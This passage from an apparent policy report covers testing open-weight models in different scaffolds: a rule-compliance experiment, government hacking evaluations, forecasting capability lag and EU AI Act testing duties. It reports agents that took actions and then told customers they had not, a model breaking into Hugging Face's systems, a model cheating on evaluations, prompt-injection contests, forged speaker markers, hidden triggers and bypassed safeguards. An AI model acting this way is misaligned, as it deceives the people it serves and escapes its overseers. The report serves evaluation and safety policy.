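Huyut wrote 39 situations, each in two wordings, with and without pressure from an impatient customer. This gave 156 cases for each pairing of model and scaffold, and 3,120 runs in total. Software graded each run from the agent's actions and messages, counting it as correct if the agent did everything the rules required and nothing they forbade. The table shows the percentage of correct runs and the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffolds.

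| Scaffold | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Policy search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Long history | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

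Averaged over the four models, the scaffolds differ by less than five points. But Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last with policy search. The scaffold had a statistically significant effect on Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a borderline significant effect on Gemma. Huyut detected no effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Huyut also tested for an interaction, meaning whether the scaffolds affected the models differently, and found p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the scaffolds affected every model alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time. There is therefore good evidence that the scaffold matters for some of these models, but only suggestive evidence that it matters more for some than for others. The models' rankings are also uncertain because neighbouring models' margins of error overlap.

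The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of runs without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it miscounted days the same way as the agent it was checking. None of the scaffolds fixed this, but adding a few lines of date code could, and a deployer who ran the test would know to add them.

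In about 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that it was too late to cancel. Huyut's scripted follow-up question may have encouraged this, and the figure relies on two AI judges whose labels he checked on a sample. Still, a bank that read only the conversations would have recorded these runs as correct refusals. The letting agency should likewise check its payment log rather than the agent's account of what it paid.

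Huyut did all this as the sole author, with Claude drafting the design and writing the code, so a medium-sized company could run a similar test. He has published the cases, the policy and the code for others to adapt. If a deployer's agent passes every case, the test may be too easy. In Huyut's first attempt, which used a short manual and simple questions, every scaffold scored at least 97%. Differences appeared only after he added calendar dates, a longer manual and a second customer message.

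The experiment measures how often an agent breaks rules while serving ordinary customers. It doesn't measure the limits of what someone could get the weights to do. Huyut had no reason to test those limits, and ran the models with their reasoning modes off. Qwen's 93.6% result is useful to a bank deploying the agent, but it can't be used to judge whether the same weights could help someone break into a bank.

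### Protections outside the weights

OpenAI reports a much larger benefit from a scaffold than Huyut found with his reviewer. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, a difficult hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt, neither of which was in use during the incident.

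The word "can" suggests that the result describes a favourable case rather than an average one. The result also concerns the model's propensity to attack, and the weights remain just as capable of doing so. ChatGPT's scaffold and prompt discourage a model from breaking in unasked, but someone who wants a break-in would not use them.

Open weights come without a scaffold or system prompt. A hobbyist who downloads them may never see the protections the developer uses. A business may leave those protections out because they use extra tokens or block legitimate work, and an attacker will delete them. A deployer such as a letting agency can add its own approval steps and filters, so EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a personal newsletter that discusses OpenAI's finding, goes too far in saying "open weights == no controls". But a releaser can't count on anyone adding protections, so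 it should test the model without them, while a deployer should test with the ones it will use.

### Vendors, free scaffolds and their customers

A company that sells an agent is in the best position to test it. It can limit which models it supports, see at least some of its customers' usage, and send everyone a fix. If it supported ten models with five standard sets of permissions and ran 156 cases on each combination, it would need 7,800 runs per update. It could automate these runs and spread the cost over all its customers.

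Few vendors publish results of this kind. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Only four had safety reports specific to the agent, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also develop the underlying models. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier's and Salesforce's, generally offered optional safeguards for customers to set up. Vendors may test more than they publish. Nearly all of these agents ran on closed models, so vendors that use open-weight models may behave differently.

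People who build free scaffolds have much less control. OpenClaw's users, for example, choose the model themselves, so its developers can only advise them. *Prompt injection*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, tells users to pick the newest and strongest model for any agent with tools and to avoid smaller or older ones. It cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attempts to trick agents into doing something harmful and hiding it from the user. The attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hobbyist with an ordinary laptop may be able to run only the small models that the page advises against.

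Scaffold builders control the default settings, which many users never change. In OpenClaw, users can choose whether to run the agent's tools in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer.

Scaffold builders can also test how their code handles the main families of open-weight models. Models such as Qwen and Llama use special markers to tell one speaker from another. An attacker could forge these markers to pass off an email as an instruction from the user, so OpenClaw removes them from outside text. Builders can't test a fine-tuned model that someone will upload next month, but they could ship a short test with the code. When a user connected an unfamiliar model, the scaffold would run it on twenty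 dummy emails with planted instructions and keep the payment and command tools off if the model obeyed any of the instructions.

Companies that use these scaffolds know the most about their own risks, but many test informally. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams studied in depth had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions on live users. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the same research's survey of 306 practitioners, 74% depended mainly on people to judge results. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

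These surveys mostly cover whether the product works, and tests of whether it is safe are probably rarer. A company that buys an agent can ask the vendor for test results and make them a condition of the contract. A company that installs free code usually has nobody to ask, so it has to do the vendor's share of the testing as well as its own.

### Dangers a deployer cannot judge

The letting agency has no good reason to test its agent for help with biological weapons. Its staff couldn't tell a dangerous answer about virology from a plausible mistake, and a collection of such questions and answers would itself be a hazard. They also can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a model passed because the test was in that data, or whether someone trained a hidden trigger into a converted copy. Thousands of other businesses using the same weights would also be repeating work that a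 releaser or public evaluator could do better and only once.

Some scaffold builders have the expertise to run safety evaluations. XBOW employs people who understand hacking, and a firm that connects models to laboratory robots would need people who understand biology. These companies also add the tools most likely to make a model dangerous in their field. It is reasonable to expect much more testing from them than from the makers of an email assistant.

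Publishing such a scaffold as free code is much like releasing model weights, because nobody can recall either one. But the danger may appear only when someone connects a stronger model a year later, and by then the builder may have abandoned the project. It is fair to ask builders to test with the best open-weight model available on the day of publication, but not with every later model unless someone pays for it.

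A duty to test won't constrain attackers, who are already breaking more serious laws. An attacker who downloads the weights and writes a scaffold is both the scaffold builder and the deployer, so if a rule assigns testing only to those two roles, no honest party is responsible for it. This is a problem for any proposal to regulate downstream developers in place of releasers. Such rules can still make attacks harder indirectly, by affecting which scaffolds honest builders publish and by making legitimate systems harder to break into.

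### What releasers could hand over

A scaffold builder would benefit most from the exact conditions of the releaser's tests: the scaffold's code, the prompts, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts. Suppose a releaser's model scored 40 on a hacking test, and the releaser allowed 15 more points for better scaffolds. A builder with the original scaffold can first check that it also gets 40. If the builder's own product then scores 57, above the 55 the releaser allowed for, the builder knows the allowance was too small. Without the original scaffold, the builder couldn't tell whether the extra 17 points came from its product or from a difference in the test.

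The builder also needs test tasks. Releasers can publish many of the tasks that test for ordinary misconduct, while keeping some private in case the public ones end up in training data. They shouldn't publish detailed tasks about weapons. Instead, a releaser or an evaluator could run the builder's scaffold on private tasks and return only the score, so the builder also wouldn't have to hire experts such as virologists.

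A list of known weaknesses would help deployers decide what to test first. It might include trouble with dates, poor results on long inputs, and any dangers the releaser did not examine. Some of this information would also help attackers. Wallace and colleagues reported that gpt-oss misjudged time limits and gave up on promising approaches, and any scaffold builder, including an attacker, could use that finding to decide what to fix. Releasers can reasonably withhold details about failures on hacking tasks while publishing details about failures on ordinary tasks such as processing invoices.

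Releasers could also provide a recommended system prompt and a scaffold with approvals switched on by default, along with test results with and without them. A hobbyist who kept the defaults would then have some protection.

All this information has to stay with the model when other people convert it, since the most popular copy may come from someone other than the releaser, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A machine-readable file could identify the exact weights the releaser tested, and anyone who altered them could add to it what they changed and which tests they repeated.

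Staufer and colleagues argue that companies at every layer need to share more information about risks, which would include reports from builders to releasers. A builder whose product raises a hacking score by 17 points should have a private contact at the releaser, because publishing the result immediately could point attackers to that combination of model and scaffold. The releaser could then repeat the test, warn the companies that host the model, and leave a larger safety margin for its next release.

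## Government and independent testing after release

A government institute or a specialist firm can test for dangers that a deployer such as a letting agency cannot judge. Once the weights are public, its staff can run them in whichever scaffolds are popular at the time. Other evaluators can repeat the test on the same weights, and one good set of results can serve every business that uses the model.

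Outside evaluators cannot prevent a release or recall copies, so their work matters only if repositories, hosting companies and defenders act on it. Some users may never hear the evaluators' warnings. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

Open models can be easier to test than closed ones. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5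 in both areas, though the unfinished benchmark weakens the hacking comparison with Opus. The Next Web does not say which scaffold, if any, SaferAI used, so it is hard to tell how much better GLM-5.2 might do in a different one.

### The American and British evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reduced such refusals by testing closed models with their external safeguards switched off. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

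For agent tasks, CAISI used the plain ReAct loop that comes with Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. On most tests, it allowed half a million or a million tokens per task, counting each input token as a fraction of an output token. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, ran in a version of the same loop with a limit of 300 messages. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

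| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (stages of an attack reached) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking-contest challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

CAISI did not try a more elaborate scaffold. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. On the mathematics tests, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place. The hacking scores therefore compare models fairly in one simple scaffold, and are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from GLM-5.2.

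The comparison was still useful. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which the model could not have seen in training.

CAISI turns scores into a lag by giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assuming that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tests, then rescales them so that a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model that succeeds at a task half the time would succeed 91% of the time with 400 more points. CAISI then looks for an earlier closed model of similar ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December in overall ability. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.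 But θ measures a model's ability inside CAISI's loop, so a scaffold that helped one model more than another would change the lag even if the weights and release dates stayed the same.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reached a similar figure by comparing scores directly. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while eight usually need over ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

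The upper end comes from The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and then stalled around step 11.

UK AISI does not name its scaffold or report results from more than one. It did no special elicitation and says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the open models. Without results from a second scaffold, it is hard to know whether "slightly" is right. The estimate for short tasks looks fairly robust, because each open model still matched the same closed models with a budget 20 times larger and a fuller set of tasks. The network result is more doubtful, because UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because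 they could not keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might well fix the second problem, as Wang and Huang's did for much smaller models on office tasks, and the seven months would then shrink.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, while the company still offered it only as a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average reached step 17 of the network attack. CAISI had earlier given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between these reports mean little.

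Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is one in ten, another set of ten runs would have about a 35% chance of showing no successes. An attacker who made 22 runs would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### From a lag to a warning

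UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, and security agencies increasingly plan on that basis. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June call to action from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep strong hacking ability from malicious users.

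The GLM-5.3 release is a rough test of this reasoning. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build complete attacks on its own. UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between August and November, though UK AISI had warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 in mid-August. At the end of September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own.

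Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives their main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete ExploitBench attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%, where GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

Other evaluators also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the firm's best result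 from an open model.

Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

Forecasting when open models will become dangerous from their lag behind closed models depends on testing the closed models in a strong scaffold. In a hypothetical case, the danger threshold is a score of 60, and in January the best closed model scores 60 in a strong scaffold and 48 in a plain one. If closed models gain four points a month, an evaluator who uses only the plain scaffold will not see a score of 60 until April. If open models trail closed ones by five months, that evaluator will expect a dangerous open model in September. Attackers who use the strong scaffold could have one in June, provided the scaffold helps open models as much as closed ones.

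The forecast can also fail because the lag is an average over past releases. An open developer may concentrate on one skill and reach it before any closed developer does, so testers would have no warning from closed models. GLM-5.3 shows how quickly specialised training can work. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that, by Z.ai's account, all its gains came from further training. The July tests of GLM-5.2 did not include such training, which a well-funded attacker could have tried on the published weights.

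The lag can also lengthen. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of Chinese models' apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, American companies could slow their rivals by preventing the extraction or by keeping their strongest models private. Developers may also deliberately limit a skill, as Moonshot did by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. UK AISI measured only hacking, so its figure of four to seven months doesn't show how soon open models will match closed ones in biology.

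Price also matters. At the developers' list prices in July, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with $10,000 could therefore make 117 attempts with the closed model or 217 with the open one. If a cheaper open model performs as well as a closed one with the same number of tokens, an attacker on a fixed budget can do more with the open model.

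### When to test again

If the developer offers a hosted version, the first test should come before the weights are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its controls. Outsiders could use such a delay to start warning people, as the two institutes did with Kimi K3.

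虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the Center for a New American Security, describes a proposal for the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. CAISI took 22 days to complete its report on GLM-5.2. Three days are enough to run automatic tests in a scaffold that already works, but hardly enough to find out how the model fails and build a better scaffold. A quick first result would be useful if everyone treated it as a lower bound and a fuller assessment followed.

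After that, it makes more sense to retest in response to particular events than on a fixed timetable. Good reasons to retest include a new scaffold that clearly beats the old ones on harmless tasks, a new kind of tool (such as a connection to laboratory equipment), and a fine-tuned copy that becomes more popular than the original. After an attack that used the model, testers should also test it in the attacker's scaffold if investigators can recover it.

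Evaluators need not repeat every test each time. They could keep a short list of tasks that the model nearly solved, since those are the ones it is most likely to solve with a better scaffold. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model sometimes ran its own code or got into the internal network even in challenges it failed. If a new scaffold took GLM-5.2 past step 11 of the network attack, that alone would justify a full set of tests.

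*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models on the risks named in the EU's code of practice. Its hacking grade is based on how models respond to requests for help, rated from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. Anyone could rerun this test cheaply for each new model, but the grade might not change when a scaffold makes the same weights better at hacking.

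Some problems would go undetected in all these tests. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a model could have a hidden trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could try a hundred scaffolds without setting it off.

### Who pays

Computing is a small part of the cost. At $46 a run, testing ten models of GLM-5.2's size in five scaffolds, with ten runs of the network attack each, would take 500 runs and cost about $23,000. Building the simulated network, writing good scaffolds and reading the transcripts require scarce experts and cost far more. Evaluators need to read the transcripts because scores can be misleading. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular also caught the model violating instructions in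 separate evaluations.

No single deployer has much reason to pay for independent testing after release, since its competitors would get the results free. This common argument for public funding is a good one here. Governments could instead charge releasers, but they would struggle to collect from a foreign company or an anonymous group that uploads a modified copy. An evaluator paid by releasers also has a reason to be lenient with them, unless a public body chooses the evaluator.

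Rivals and security firms already do some testing at their own expense, and they choose what to test and publish. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers distrust open models, and CAISI is an American agency judging Chinese products. Public weights partly guard against bias, because Z.ai or anyone else who doubts a result can run the same model again.

Hedlin proposes that the US government commit to paying American developers for open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. If the payment depended on tests in several scaffolds, evaluators might have some influence while the developer could still withhold the weights.

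### Whether the results help attackers

Attackers can use a published ranking to choose which model to download. This probably helps them little, since developers advertise their own scores and attackers can try the leading models themselves. The details of the evaluations are more sensitive, above all the code of a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that opaque evaluations may keep dangerous information from spreading but are harder to check for quality or compare. As a compromise, CAISI publishes its scores and describes its set-up but keeps some of its test questions private. A similar approach seems right for scaffolds. An evaluator could first warn the makers of vulnerable software, then publish how much a dangerous scaffold improves a model's performance and share the code only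 with other trusted evaluators. With an ordinary software flaw, the delay before publication lasts until the maker issues a fix, but with open weights it only gives defenders time to protect the systems those weights could be used to attack.

### Whether outside testing excuses the releaser

Testing by governments and independent groups might encourage developers to do less of their own. Z.ai released no safety framework for GLM-5.2, yet within two months of publication CAISI, UK AISI, SaferAI and Irregular had evaluated the model without Z.ai having to organise any of the work. A developer that expects this can save the expense of its own tests and later cite the absence of official warnings as if it were approval. There is also a reasonable case for leaving the work to outsiders, who may know more about weapons than a small developer does and have less stake in a good result.

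An outsider's test of published weights comes too late to inform the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a developer should use a rigorous risk assessment to decide how open to make a model. Outside tests can supplement that assessment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, presents the developer's own tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control, supported by third-party evaluations.

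Z.ai's later conduct only weakly supports the fear that outside testing makes developers lazy. After outsiders had tested GLM-5.2, the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to run its own checks, but these did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200.

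Outside testing would weaken the releaser's duty mainly if regulators wrote rules that accepted it as a substitute. Evaluators can at least make it clear when a developer has reported no tests of its own. CAISI lists its findings on GLM-5.2 beside those of the developer, Z.ai, and notes that Z.ai reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards.

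## How European Union law divides the duty to test

Under European Union law, the developer of a highly capable model must run its own tests even if outsiders also test it after release. The AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for the supplier of a model, the supplier of a system built on it and the organisation that uses the system. Only the supplier of the model has to look for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons.

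### Model, system and deployer

The provider of a model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. For an open-weight model, the provider is normally the organisation that releases the weights. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository or the developer is based outside the EU.

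A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU market. If a scaffold builder then puts the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the guidelines treat the builder as the provider of the model. This is the one clear case in which a company that only wrote a scaffold takes on the developer's duties.

All providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have some duties, such as having a copyright policy. Only providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have to test for serious dangers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models have to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing. They also have to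 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Some strong open models may fall below that line. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Such a model still belongs to the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate it. But without the presumption, the releaser has little reason to check whether its capabilities match.

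The scaffold builder is usually the system's provider. The provider must carry out a formal assessment only if the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on the system's purpose. The Act lists high-risk purposes in areas such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and it also treats AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products as high-risk. A business that builds an agent for its own use can be both the system's provider and its deployer.

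| Role under the Act | Usual actor | What it must evaluate | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Weight releaser | Serious dangers, before release and throughout the model's life | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of any other general-purpose model | Weight releaser | No required tests for serious dangers | – |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Scaffold builder, or a business that builds its own | Risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for safety components in products |
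| Deployer of a high-risk system | Business using the system | For some deployers, effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, set the dates for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that systems already in use before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until December 2027, the releaser of a systemic-risk model is therefore the only actor in the chain subject to the Act's main testing duties. The letting agency's plumber-booking agent would probably not be high-risk even after that.

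### Why publishing the weights is not enough

Providers of some open models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for access. The provider may sell optional support but may not use a licence that requires large companies to pay.

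The exemption assumes that a published model is already transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so open releasers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. They can skip other documents, including a record of the model's testing and the results, which scaffold builders would find useful.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines say that an open licence is not sufficient reason to excuse their providers. This is sensible, because publishing weights lets other people examine a danger but does not show that anyone has done so, and it makes the danger harder to control. The exemption never covered the duty to evaluate, so the developer of a systemic-risk model cannot avoid testing by releasing its weights.

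### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

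When a model's weights are open, the Commission's AI Office could run the model in the newest scaffold without asking the releaser for access. The Office would then be a public evaluator that can do more than warn people.

Much of the known enforcement so far consists of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. These companies can use it to complain about a model provider's failure to comply, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. A scaffold builder could therefore report a releaser whose tests seem inadequate.

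In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and others object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the means to check evaluation results. Such checks matter particularly for scaffolds, because a score alone does not show whether the scaffold was weak.

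National authorities will enforce many of the rules for high-risk systems, and they are less prepared. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

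For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the line is 2 × 10^25. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the line at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a sixth of the line that would otherwise apply to this model. A modifier who crosses the line for a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and reduce its risks.

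The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the computation threshold. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. Vonk put the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which would pay for 600 hours on a graphics processor at $2 an hour. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the processor would perform fewer than 10^21 operations in that time, thousands of times below even the lower threshold.

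Building a scaffold uses no training computation, so it cannot reach the threshold of one third of the original model's training computation, however much capability it adds. Imbue's scaffold nearly tripled Kimi K2.5's score on the ARC puzzles and would count as zero. Even if the Commission counted the computation needed to run the model, few builders would come close. Training a model with N parameters active per token on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the threshold is about 2ND. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so a builder would have to process D tokens, as many as the developer used for training. If D is 50 trillion, this equals 500,000 runs of UK AISI's simulated network attack at 100 million tokens each.

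The rule applies differently if someone trains the same skill into the weights. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on a scaffold's successful runs. Someone who did this with a systemic-risk model and kept the data private would have to count the computation used to generate all the runs, including the discarded ones.

The guidelines leave limited room for a case-by-case finding against a scaffold builder. The one-third figure is only indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and the underlying test is whether capabilities or risk have changed significantly. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, also describes the test as case by case. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also gives the argument some support, because its glossary lists "versions with access to different tools" among the possible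 versions of a model.

But the Commission would first have to show that the builder had modified the model rather than built a system around it. The Commission's guidelines treat modification almost entirely as further training, and say that a company which integrates a model into a product may be the provider of the system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives a customer chatbot as an example of integration without material modification. The Commission's FAQ is stricter than its guidelines and says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A scaffold builder therefore has little reason to expect the Commission to find that it modified the model, though only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

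The Commission's own reasoning makes it hard to justify passing no model-level duty to scaffold builders. The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. The provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of many scaffolds written after release either.

The official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and showed no revision as of May 2026. Secondary sources disagree about whether the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so its dates are probably mistakes.

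### The scaffolds a releaser has to test

Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't follow it must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access.

The code's safety chapter applies to models rather than complete systems, but companies that sign it accept that their assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software people may integrate the model into and the computation available when it runs. A company that releases a model cannot defend a low score just by pointing out that someone else wrote the scaffold.

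Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum standards. The releaser must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenarios. It must also match the expected conditions of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. Those conditions cover uses the releaser is planning or considering. They also cover scaffolds that people already use with similar models, if the releaser knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

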